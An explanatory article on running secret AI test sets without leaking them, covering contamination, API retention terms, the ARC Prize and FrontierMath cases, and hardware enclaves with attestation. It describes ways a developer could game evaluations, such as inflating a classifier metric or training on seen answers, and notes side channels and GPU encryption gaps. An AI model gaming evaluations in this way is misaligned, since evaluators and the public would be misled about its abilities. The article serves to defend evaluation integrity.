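# Running secret AI test sets in isolated environments: confidentiality, contamination and the limits of enclaves

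## What is being protected, and from whom

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of questions or tasks and scores its answers. Researchers publish many of these test sets in full, including the answer key, so that anyone can rerun the test and check the result. Other sets stay secret because their owners fear that published questions will end up in the next model's training data or teach readers something dangerous.

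Test questions are easy to keep secret while they stay on their owner's disk. To run the test, however, the owner has to send them to the model, which usually runs on someone else's machine, and whoever operates that machine can ordinarily read everything that passes through it. The owner therefore needs a way to run the test there and get a trustworthy score back without the operator reading the questions.

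### Evaluator, model owner and host

A secret test involves three roles. The evaluator owns the test questions and wants a trustworthy result. The model owner holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model under test. The host operates the machine the test runs on. One organisation often fills two of these roles, and the risks depend on which two.

The model owner is usually also the host. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which outside evaluators reach a proprietary model through an application programming interface (API), a service run by the model owner that accepts text over the internet and returns the model's reply. The evaluator carries nearly all the risk of a leak, because the test questions are sent to the owner while the model's weights never leave the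 owner's control.

If the evaluator hosts the test, the developer has to hand over the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that lets researchers volunteer their models for testing in a sequestered testbed. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the models are tested on blind data, the isolation is meant to keep test data out of training, and the first three tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. This arrangement makes the questions much safer, but developers have good reason not to put their weights on a machine they don't control. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models on the order of tens of millions of dollars.

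A cloud company can also host the test, in which case an outsider holds both the questions and the weights. This helps only if the outsider is neutral or cannot read them.

Finally, the model owner can evaluate its own model. This removes the need for secrecy between owner and evaluator, but the public has to take the company's word for the score. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, complains that the US government depends too heavily on developers assessing their own systems. It has a commercial interest in saying so and counts those developers among its partners, but its point about independence is valid regardless of those interests.

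### Two reasons for secrecy

The first reason to keep test items secret is that contamination can make scores unreliable. Contamination is a model's exposure, in training or tuning, to test items or close variants of them. A contaminated model may score well because it remembers the answers, and its score then doesn't show how it would do on new problems. Developers train language models on large parts of the internet, so a published question can get into the training data by accident. The usual defence is a held-out set, a group of test items that the evaluator keeps unpublished.

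The other reason to keep a test set secret is that its contents may be dangerous. A test of whether a model can help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack may need questions that contain sensitive details and an answer key that contains more of them.

Who poses the main threat depends on why the questions are secret. If the aim is to keep a measurement valid, it is the model owner, because one copy in its training data spoils its score even if nobody else sees the file. The evaluator can repair the damage by writing new questions, though this is slow and expensive. If the questions contain hazardous content, a stolen or forwarded copy is a bigger worry than the model owner's safety team reading them, and writing new questions doesn't undo a leak. An arrangement can therefore be adequate for one purpose but not the other. For example, a contract that forbids training on the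 questions protects the measurement if the model owner keeps to it, but does little to stop a thief who finds them in a log.

### DualChem, a partly public secret

Scale's chemistry benchmark DualChem, released on 28 October 2026, shows how these reasons combine in practice. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, presents it as the first benchmark from Scale's research agreement with a NIST centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Government experts advised on its scope and question categories. It covers dual-use chemistry, where the same answer could support legitimate research or do harm.

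Much about the test is public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions, in domains including molecular design and synthesis procedures. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Sehwag also told FedScoop that one type of question is about how to synthesise a protein.

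Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that "the data is held out". It is unclear from the article whether "data" includes the reference answers and grading instructions as well as the questions, or whether Scale has released a sample, so this is not enough evidence to call DualChem wholly secret. Fenkell described a measurement problem, with models "overfitting" to widely distributed tests. FedScoop does not quote him on the danger of circulating the questions, although that worry seems at least as natural for a chemistry test set.

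A test set held out from the public may still reach the companies that host the models being tested. FedScoop does not report how Scale accessed the 30 models, but if it used the proprietary ones in the ordinary way, through their owners' APIs, it has already sent the questions to several companies' machines.

Unlike a secret test set, WMDP-Chem is public. It is the chemistry part of a benchmark on knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it with the reference labels supplied. Models in that comparison score between 58.6% and 78.2%, where random guessing would give 25%. Anyone can repeat the measurement, but they can also train on the set, and it can contain only questions that its makers were willing to publish.

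### What else needs protection

A test's reference answers may be more sensitive than its prompts, though the prompts get most of the attention. A question about a laboratory procedure can be fairly harmless even when its correct answer is hazardous. Leaked answers also do the most damage to the accuracy of test results, because a model trained on the questions and answers together has less to work out.

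Open-ended questions need a grading rubric, a list of what a correct answer must contain. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, domain experts write the rubrics and a language model applies them. A good rubric is close to a worked answer, so it deserves the same protection as an answer key. In some cyber tests, the answer key is a "flag", a piece of hidden text that the model must find in a target computer system.

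Evaluators can easily forget to protect model outputs, because they did not write them. A correct reply to a hazardous question is also hazardous, and replies often repeat enough of the question for a reader to reconstruct it.

Facts about the test as a whole can also be sensitive, though evaluators often publish its topic and size. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, states that its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions and covers topics such as virus isolation and tissue culture. Publishing these details seems worth the risk, since readers need to know what a score measures. However, a model owner who knows the topic can train towards it, and a host who knows the size can look for a batch of that many requests.

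Bucknall and colleagues add the scoring method to the list. If a developer knows that an evaluator will look only at a classifier's true positive rate (the share of real cases that it catches), the developer can raise that number by making the classifier flag more of everything, without improving the system. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and behaved differently outside it. They point out that an AI developer may not need to detect the test, since developers usually know when one is taking place and control the system throughout.

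### One prompt through an ordinary API

Suppose an evaluator sends a single secret virology question to a commercial model. In a typical set-up it takes the following path.

1. On the evaluator's computer, a test program reads the question from a file and adds instructions. The question is in plain text here, on a machine the evaluator controls.
2. On the internet, standard web encryption scrambles the request. An eavesdropper on the line can see that a message passed and roughly how long it was, but cannot read it.
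3. At the model owner's gateway, a server decrypts the request, checks the account and counts the usage. The question is in plain text again, now on someone else's machine.
4. Filters may check the prompt for misuse, and the provider may store a copy in a log. Both work on plain text, and the copy can outlast the test by a long time. A question about viruses is of course just the kind that a misuse filter is built to catch, and a provider may pass what it catches to a human reviewer.
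5. On the machine that runs the model, software cuts the text into tokens (numbered fragments of words) and the processors compute on them. Anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn the numbers back into words, so this counts as plain text as well. It sits in main memory and in the memory of the graphics processors.
6. The reply forms in the same memory. It is in plain text until the server encrypts it for the journey back, and the provider may log it too.
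7. The evaluator's computer decrypts the reply, and someone or something grades it. A multiple-choice answer needs only a comparison of letters. An open-ended one may go to a grading model, and if that model sits behind another company's API, the question, the rubric and the reply all arrive there together in plain text.

Encrypting a test question as it travels over the internet protects it from outsiders but not from the host running the model. Some providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store a customer's prompts and outputs, but the host's machines still handle the question in plain text while the model answers. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers apply such terms to external evaluations, or whether an evaluator could verify that they do. The AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, lists non-logging guarantees as one way for evaluators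 to protect the integrity of their tests.

The doubt has already changed how evaluators work. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a fully private test set and a "semi-private" one, which is unpublished but exposed to commercial APIs. Bucknall and colleagues say OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set because testing it on the private set would have exposed those questions to an API.

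An enclave is meant to close the gap in protection between the gateway and the reply. It is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates from the host, and is also called a trusted execution environment. An enclave that holds a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system, is called a confidential virtual machine. The evaluator encrypts the question so that only software inside the enclave can decrypt it, and the host passes along text it cannot read.

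The evaluator needs evidence that the other end is an enclave running the agreed program. Attestation provides this through a report, signed with a key rooted in the chip, that identifies the software the enclave is running. A valid report does not show whether that software has flaws. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly to preserve secrecy, and a smaller one has fewer places for a fault.

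A side channel is a way for information to escape through the by-products of a computation. A host that cannot read a question may still see how long the model took to answer, how large the messages were, or which parts of memory the program touched. These traces may reveal little, but they are sometimes enough to identify a question from a list of candidates.

### The mutual privacy problem

The model owner, like the evaluator, has information to protect, and Bucknall and colleagues cover both sides in one definition. The model owner M and the evaluator E have sets of information Iₘ and Iₑ, which may overlap. Each side's private set, Pₘ or Pₑ, is the part of its own information that it wants to keep from the other. Its required set, Rₘ or Rₑ, is the part of the other's information that it may demand for the evaluation.

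There is a privacy problem if the evaluator requires something the model owner wants to keep private (Pₘ ∩ Rₑ is not empty), or if the model owner requires something the evaluator wants to keep private (Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is not empty). If both are true, the problem is mutual. The paper's written explanation of Pₘ ∩ Rₑ reverses the two parties.

"Information" here includes models, datasets and assurances that a claim is true. The model owner's private information may include the weights, the architecture and the training data. The evaluator may want some of these, or at least proof of which version of the model it is testing, because the owner could submit one version for the test and sell another.

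The other intersection is less obvious, because the model owner may have no explicit need to view the test questions, as Bucknall and colleagues concede. It does want assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and handles confidential access securely, and the simplest way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator does, which includes seeing the questions. This suggests that the conflict is partly avoidable, since a method that gave the model owner the same assurance without showing it the questions would remove the intersection. Double-blind evaluation, in which the model owner does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the weights, aims to do roughly this.

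Some people defend letting model owners watch evaluations. After an audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that giving evaluators wider access would bring many of the same benefits, though evaluators would have to rediscover some things. That is plausible, but evaluators now depend mostly on voluntary agreements, and a model owner who dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

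### Four positions and four questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some would rely on contracts, in which the host promises not to log, read or train on the questions, and the evaluator relies on law and reputation to enforce that promise. Others would use hardware enclaves, so that the host cannot easily read the questions even if it wants to. A third group would use cryptography to replace trust in a chip with mathematical guarantees. A fourth would not rely on secret tests, and would gain confidence in a model's abilities by other means.

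Four questions divide them:

- Can the host, who has physical possession of the machine, break into the enclave? The case for enclaves needs the answer to be "no", or "only at a cost that nobody would pay for a test set". Doubts about it are the main argument for cryptography.
- What can the host learn without breaking in, from side channels? If timing and message sizes give away a lot, encrypting the content is not enough.
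- What leaves the enclave with permission? Somebody receives the scores, the replies and the error messages, and a perfect wall does not help with what goes out through the door. Contracts may be needed here whatever the hardware does.
- Does hiding the questions prevent contamination? If a model can get an inflated score from close variants that it met elsewhere, secrecy buys less than its cost suggests, and the case against secret tests gets stronger.

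## The case for relying on contracts and no-logging promises

Outside evaluators of commercial models mostly use the simplest of the four arrangements. They send their questions to the model owner's servers, and the owner promises not to keep them or train on them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that no-logging rules and contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". They give no evidence for this, and they were writing for Google DeepMind, which tests its own models with outside partners. But their article announces a pilot of a technical replacement with a Gemini model, so it isn't simply a defence of the existing arrangement.

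The best argument for contracts is that they work now, on the models people most want to test. The evaluator needs an account and a signed agreement, and nobody has to buy or set up a special machine. The model, however large, stays on the hardware its owner already uses. The test can also be long and complicated. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, a model can write and run Python code and use up to a million tokens on a single problem. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the puzzle benchmark, consists of interactive games that a model plays one action at a time. Any technical scheme would have to handle tests like these before it could replace the ordinary API.

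### What zero data retention covers

By default, OpenAI logs API prompts and replies for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but it doesn't train on them unless the customer opts in. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of those logs, but OpenAI has to approve the request. Under the terms in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest" (in lasting storage) after returning the reply.

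Both companies' promises allow them to keep some data. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so a record that someone's prompts looked dangerous can outlast the prompts. OpenAI may store encrypted intermediate results on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours, which avoids repeating computation when several prompts begin the same way.

The promise doesn't cover some features because they cannot work without storing data. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days, data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days, and transcripts of its hosted agents until the customer deletes them. OpenAI's exclusions include uploaded files, batches, hosted agents and its own service for running evaluations. Anthropic's API lets customers with zero data retention use excluded features, so one wrong setting in a test program can put the questions into storage.

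An evaluator can avoid most of this in an agent test by running the tools on its own computers. The model outputs a command, the evaluator's machine runs it, and only text passes between them. Anthropic's terms cover this arrangement. It takes more work than using the hosted version, but it lets the evaluator run long agent tasks with zero data retention.

The exceptions for safety and law are harder to avoid. Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it, and may keep the inputs and outputs of a session for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. After written notice, it may also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer on particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it.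 These rules are reasonable for a company worried about misuse, but they work badly for hazardous test sets, which are the most likely to be flagged.

Anthropic keeps prompts and replies from its strongest models for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these as the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards, most recently the 5.2 versions, added on 9 November 2026. The company is offering eligible customers a temporary option to use the Fable models with zero data retention for "their own internal business applications". It is unclear whether an outside benchmark counts as one, and Anthropic may withdraw the option.

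OpenAI, by contrast, previewed a system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would see the type and severity of an alert but not the prompts behind it, which would protect an evaluator from a curious employee. But OpenAI's software would still have to read the questions, and the evaluator would have to trust the company's account of what the software does.

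### ARC Prize's three levels of secrecy

ARC Prize, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI, does not assume that these promises hold perfectly. Its rules, set out in *ARC Prize Verified*, divide tasks by how far it is willing to expose them.

| Set | Who can see the tasks | What can run on them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Any model |
| Semi-private | The foundation, and the companies whose servers receive the tasks | Commercial models through their APIs, and selected open-source submissions |
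| Fully private | A small number of trusted parties | Competition programs that run without internet access |

For ARC-AGI-2, the version before the current one, the semi-private and private sets have 120 tasks each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, calls the private set "theoretically free from leakage". It also makes clear that this protection keeps models such as GPT and Claude out of the competition, because outsiders can reach them only over the internet.

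ARC Prize Foundation requires zero data retention from every provider it tests on the semi-private set. It keeps web search off because a query could expose part of a task. For open-source submissions, its staff read the code to check that it does not log the tasks or call unknown services, then run it themselves. The foundation still acknowledges that the set may leak to a limited extent over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year so that the important results come from fresh tasks.

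It also watches the gap between scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public ones, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private set may have leaked. This warning sign is useful but ambiguous, because the gap will also close once models can solve nearly everything in both sets.

### FrontierMath, where a developer had the answers

In the FrontierMath case, the contract itself gave a model owner access. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced the benchmark in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI. Under the agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and received it only before the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the arrangement.

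Epoch's disclosure at that point left out who could see the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* supplied this in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

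One of the companies the benchmark was meant to measure therefore had most of the answer key. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted mistakes and said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. The safeguard against OpenAI training on the problems was a verbal agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he could not vouch for OpenAI's o3 score until Epoch had tested the model on the held-out problems.

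In its January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information without being asked. The benchmark's page now mentions OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI could see all 290 unpublished problems in the main part of the benchmark (Tiers 1–3) and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. These figures predate corrections made in June 2026.

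The held-out problems provide a rough check on the promise not to train. If OpenAI had trained on the material it could see, its models should do better there than on the rest. On Tier 4 they did worse. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 25% on the first group and 55% on the second. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better where OpenAI had the solutions, scoring 52% against 42%, but Epoch AI found that neither of the model's differences was statistically significant.

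These results are mildly reassuring, but they don't rule out a modest advantage, because the held-out groups are small (53 problems in Tiers 1–3) and may differ in difficulty from the other problems. For the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, OpenAI lacked only the solutions, which it could have paid mathematicians to work out. Testing an OpenAI model on the held-out problems also means sending them to OpenAI. After the API timed out during the GPT-5.2 Pro test, Epoch AI ran the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The check therefore depends partly on a second promise, that OpenAI does not keep and use what it receives during testing.

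### Handing over the weights, or both assets

If the evaluator hosts the test, the model owner has to rely on the evaluator's promise not to copy the weights or let anyone steal them.

The arrangement suits models whose weights are already public, since the owner no longer has to keep them secret, but the evaluator still needs enough hardware. When the maker of an open-source model offers no API, ARC Prize Foundation tests the model through another company's public service, so an outside host still receives the tasks.

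For proprietary models, handing over the weights is a much bigger request. Bucknall and colleagues point out that owners may want to restrict access to the weights even within their own companies, and that national security is another reason to protect them. NIST's sequestered testbed avoids this difficulty by relying on volunteers. A legal duty to hand over weights would make more models available for testing, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed requirement for external evaluation could seriously compromise the security of the weights.

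A neutral third party could instead hold both the evaluator's questions and the model owner's weights, much as an escrow agent holds the money during a house sale. It would run the test, report the score and delete everything. A government facility could also do this, and may be the natural choice when officials wrote the questions and already have secure buildings to keep them in.

Giving the questions and the model weights to a trusted intermediary needs no new cryptography or chips. But the model owner has to give up some control over the evaluation, which Bucknall and colleagues expect to be politically difficult, and both sides have to agree that the intermediary is trustworthy and unbiased. A large commercial model may also depend on software and hardware that its owner built for it, so moving it to the intermediary's machines could take a lot of engineering. An inspector could instead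 go to the owner's data centre and watch the staff delete the questions and logs, but would have to find every copy on a system the owner designed. The intermediary would also find it no easier than an API provider to prove that it had deleted the questions, and anyone who broke into its machines could steal both the questions and the weights.

### What a promise is worth

The main objection to all these arrangements is that outsiders cannot check whether the party holding the secret keeps its promises. An Anthropic customer can check a settings page to see whether zero data retention applies to its account, but this shows only what the company has agreed to do, not what happens on the servers.

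A leak can also be accidental. An engineer might switch on extra logging to trace a fault and forget to switch it off. The evaluator can make mistakes too. Anthropic enables zero data retention separately for each organisation a customer has on its platform, so if the evaluator runs the test from the wrong one, ordinary retention applies. Once a copy is in storage, someone may add it to a training set without knowing what it is.

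Defenders of contracts can reply that a company caught breaking its promise would lose far more than it could gain from a better score. ARC Prize Foundation can remove a result, announce the removal publicly and ban the company permanently, but the larger penalty would come from the company's other customers. OpenAI's business clients handle financial records, health data and proprietary research, and many of them rely on the same retention terms as an evaluator. If OpenAI were caught secretly keeping test questions in breach of those terms, these clients would have reason to wonder whether it had kept their data too. This seems a strong deterrent for a big company but a weak one for a small developer with few customers. ARC Prize's rules follow similar reasoning. Commercial APIs on its verified leaderboard must bring in more than $10 million a month, a requirement it expects to discourage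 tuning to the benchmark.

The form of the promise also matters. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that breaking a legally binding commitment would be riskier for OpenAI than breaking a vague verbal one, for example if a whistleblower came forward. That seems right, and asking for the terms in writing takes an evaluator little effort.

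However, the threat of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation deters a company only if it thinks it might get caught, and does much less to prevent accidents. On balance, the case for relying on contracts and promises is fairly convincing when the worry is that a major developer will deliberately train on a set of puzzles, particularly if the evaluator holds some questions back and regularly replaces the rest. It is much less convincing for hazardous questions, because suing for damages won't retrieve a leaked file and the provider's terms may let it store prompts that its filters flag.

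Evaluators also have little power to demand better terms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with compulsory 30-day retention, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests but said it would publish scores if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The refusal protected the tasks but left the public without a verified score for one of the strongest models available.

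## The case for enclaves, and how a secret test set is run in one

ARC Prize was willing to test Fable 5 without handing over its questions, and enclaves are meant to make that kind of test possible. An enclave is meant to prevent the host from reading the questions, whereas a contract gives the host reasons not to read them but leaves it able to.

An enclave's encrypted memory should protect the data even if someone has compromised the operating system, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. This would help most in cases where contracts offer the least protection. A curious administrator or a thief with a copy of the disk would see only encrypted text, as would anyone who found a forgotten debugging log.

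*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Google's Gemini pilot, gives the fullest account of how to run a secret test in an enclave. The researchers mostly work at Google or at OpenMined, which develops the software they used, so they have an interest in the method, but their claim is fairly careful. They say that an enclave gives its user privacy, because the host cannot see the data, and "veracity", because the host cannot pretend to run one program while running another. They don't claim that this removes the need for trust, but they argue that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break either guarantee.

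An evaluator who uses an enclave therefore still has to trust somebody, but somebody with less reason to want the questions. Intel has little use for a set of virology questions, while a model owner could use them to raise its score. The benefit shrinks when one company fills several roles, as in the pilot, where Google owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the evidence that the enclave was genuine.

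### A thousand prompts, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to run 1,000 secret prompts on a rented cloud machine with an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU). The model's weights are public, so only the prompts need protection. The evaluator encrypts the prompts with a data key, which is a long random number, and uploads the encrypted file. The key stays on the evaluator's own computer.

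The steps below follow Trask and colleagues. The GPU details come from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of NVIDIA's H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University.

1. Someone launches the confidential virtual machine, and the processor creates a fresh key for encrypting its memory. Whoever launched the machine can switch it off but gets no other special power over it.
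2. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before passing control to it. To measure a layer is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the test program.
3. Software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU. It confirms that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and that the hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings match NVIDIA's published values. The processor and GPU also agree on keys for encrypting what they send each other.
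4. The enclave creates a pair of keys of its own. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays inside the enclave, can decrypt it. Meanwhile, the evaluator sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The processor produces an attestation report containing the hashes, the nonce and the enclave's public key. It signs the report with a key that derives from a secret burned into the chip during manufacture.
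6. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, looks for its own nonce, and compares the hashes with the values it expects. If anything is wrong it stops, and the host is left with a file it cannot read.
7. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it. The enclave recovers the data key and uses it to decrypt the 1,000 prompts in protected memory.
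8. The test program turns the prompts into tokens. The processor encrypts these again and puts them in a buffer outside the protected memory, where the GPU can fetch them. The GPU decrypts them and runs the model.
9. The replies come back through the same kind of buffer. The enclave grades them if the parties have agreed to that, then encrypts the replies or scores for whoever should receive them.
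10. The enclave shuts down and the processor destroys its memory key, which makes anything left in main memory unreadable. The GPU wipes its own memory before anyone else can use it.

The nonce stops a host from running the right software once, saving the report, and presenting it again after changing the software. If the report did not also include the enclave's public key, a host could pass along a genuine enclave's report with its own public key, and the evaluator would send the data key to the host even after checking everything correctly. Because the processor signs the enclave's key along with the hashes, the host cannot replace it without invalidating the signature.

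Trask and colleagues recommend that each party check the report for itself. Some companies run services that will do the checking instead. NVIDIA's examines the evidence from the processor and the GPU together, and the Gemini pilot used Google's. Using a service saves effort, but the evaluator then has to trust whoever runs it, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge in Google's case.

### What the processor encrypts

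Intel calls its technology for confidential virtual machines Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD calls its version Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). In both, each virtual machine has its own temporary key, and an encryption engine on the processor encrypts data on its way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The host's software, including the hypervisor that manages the virtual machines, never gets the key, so if it reads the enclave's memory, it finds encrypted data.

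The data is in plain text inside the processor chip, since the processor has to compute on it. Encryption also doesn't by itself stop a host from tampering with memory it cannot read. AMD's earlier version, plain SEV, is weaker against such tampering, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, recommend SEV-SNP because it protects against attacks on memory integrity.

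TDX protects a whole virtual machine, including an ordinary Linux system. Another Intel technology, SGX, protects a single program. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, tried both and found TDX considerably easier for complex workloads. However, TDX requires the user to trust the entire guest operating system and its services. They also point out that TDX users have to set up disk encryption themselves. An evaluator could easily miss this step. If the test program saved the prompts to a temporary file on an unencrypted disk, the host could read them without attacking the enclave.

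The guarantee has stated limits too. The host can switch the machine off at any time. Gu and colleagues also note that the design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe the connections inside. Most of the dispute over enclaves is about whether someone with physical access to the machine can break the guarantee with a simpler attack.

### What the GPU leaves unencrypted

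A large language model does nearly all its computation on GPUs, so protecting only the main processor would help little. The H100, part of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the company's first GPU with confidential computing.

The GPU cannot read the enclave's encrypted memory directly, so the tokens in step 8 go through a separate buffer, called a bounce buffer or staging buffer. The host can read this buffer, but the prompts, weights and replies in it should be encrypted. Gu and colleagues confirmed the encryption on several of the paths they could examine, though some metadata, such as the positions of commands in a queue, was in plain text. They could not fully check the path that carries a user's data because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source.

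Once the prompts reach the H100, the GPU decrypts them and keeps them in plain text in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the GPU chip. The GPU relies on a firewall to stop the host from reading the protected part of this memory. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. When Gu and colleagues scanned these registers, about 8% returned a value in normal mode and 0.02% in confidential mode. That still left 1,042 readable fields, and the researchers called on NVIDIA to explain what these fields are for.

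The H100's other gap is NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The H100 in the Gemini pilot has only 80 GB of memory, and a model too big for one GPU has to be split across several, which exchange intermediate results for every token. NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for Hopper doesn't encrypt these exchanges, for performance reasons according to Gu and colleagues. The intermediate results are numbers rather than readable text, but they derive from the prompts. An evaluator testing a large model on several H100s would have to accept this gap.

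The sources agree that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink in hardware, but they disagree on whether it also encrypts HBM. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, does, but they couldn't rent one to test. Verma and Drean (2026), who ran tests on the later B300 in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, say that HBM is unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say that data is protected in GPU memory, but their list of four encrypted boundaries doesn't include HBM.

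The confusion may arise because NVIDIA sells different kinds of Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA's release notes say the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to external video memory, but this doesn't establish whether the HBM in the B200 and B300 is encrypted. None of these authors tried to read the memory directly. It seems safest to assume that HBM on the B200 and B300 is unencrypted, and that its protection depends on the firewall and the difficulty of opening the package.

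| Where the data is | H100 | B200 and B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the processor | Encrypted by TDX or SEV-SNP | Encrypted by TDX or SEV-SNP |
| Between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted, through a staging buffer |
| In the GPU's own memory | Plain text behind a firewall | Probably plain text behind a firewall, though sources conflict |
| Between GPUs | Plain text | Encrypted |

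Blackwell may eventually do without the staging buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a method in which the processor verifies the GPU, then lets it read protected memory directly over an encrypted link. But Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's drivers still used staging buffers on both generations, and that Linux had only begun to support the new method in February 2026. For models that need more GPUs than one machine holds, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that extends the protected area across 72 GPUs.

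### Why anyone must be able to rebuild the software

In step 6, the evaluator compares the reported hashes with the values it expects, so it needs a trustworthy source for those values. If they come from the host, a match shows only that the machine is running the file the host supplied. That file could contain a program that copies every prompt to the host, and its hash would still match, because a hash can show whether software has changed but not what it does.

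The solution is a reproducible build. Compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published source gets the same file and hash. The evaluator, or an auditor it asks, can then read the source, build it, and know that a matching hash means the enclave is running that code. Trask and colleagues point out that one person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

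Somebody still has to read and understand the code. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote login service. Its report could be accurate when the processor signs it, but an administrator could then log in and change the program. Operating systems for enclaves therefore leave out remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and restrict what applications can send out.

The lowest layers cannot be checked this way, because Intel and AMD keep the source of their processors' internal code and security firmware private. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable, because the user already depends on the same manufacturer to sign the report. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so a host cannot prepare a special version for one evaluator, and the evaluator can reject versions it considers too old. This is a good answer to the worry about a dishonest host,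 but a weaker one to the worry about a flaw in the firmware, which every customer would share.

NVIDIA's part is even harder to inspect. Gu and colleagues found that most of the components for confidential computing are closed, and had to infer what several of them do from patents and intercepted messages. An evaluator can confirm that a GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA approved, but must trust the company about what the firmware does.

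The operating system in the Gemini pilot was only partly verifiable. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without them can reproduce it. An evaluator could verify that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but could not independently verify that this version was built from the published source.

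### When both sides bring secret code

A double-blind test is harder because the model owner puts its secret weights into the same enclave as the prompts.

Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. They could agree on a short, public program that takes two bank balances and outputs the name of the richer person. One of them launches it in an enclave, both check the attestation report, and both send their balances in encrypted form. The program outputs the answer, deletes everything and shuts down. This works because both millionaires can read all the code, and only the balances are secret.

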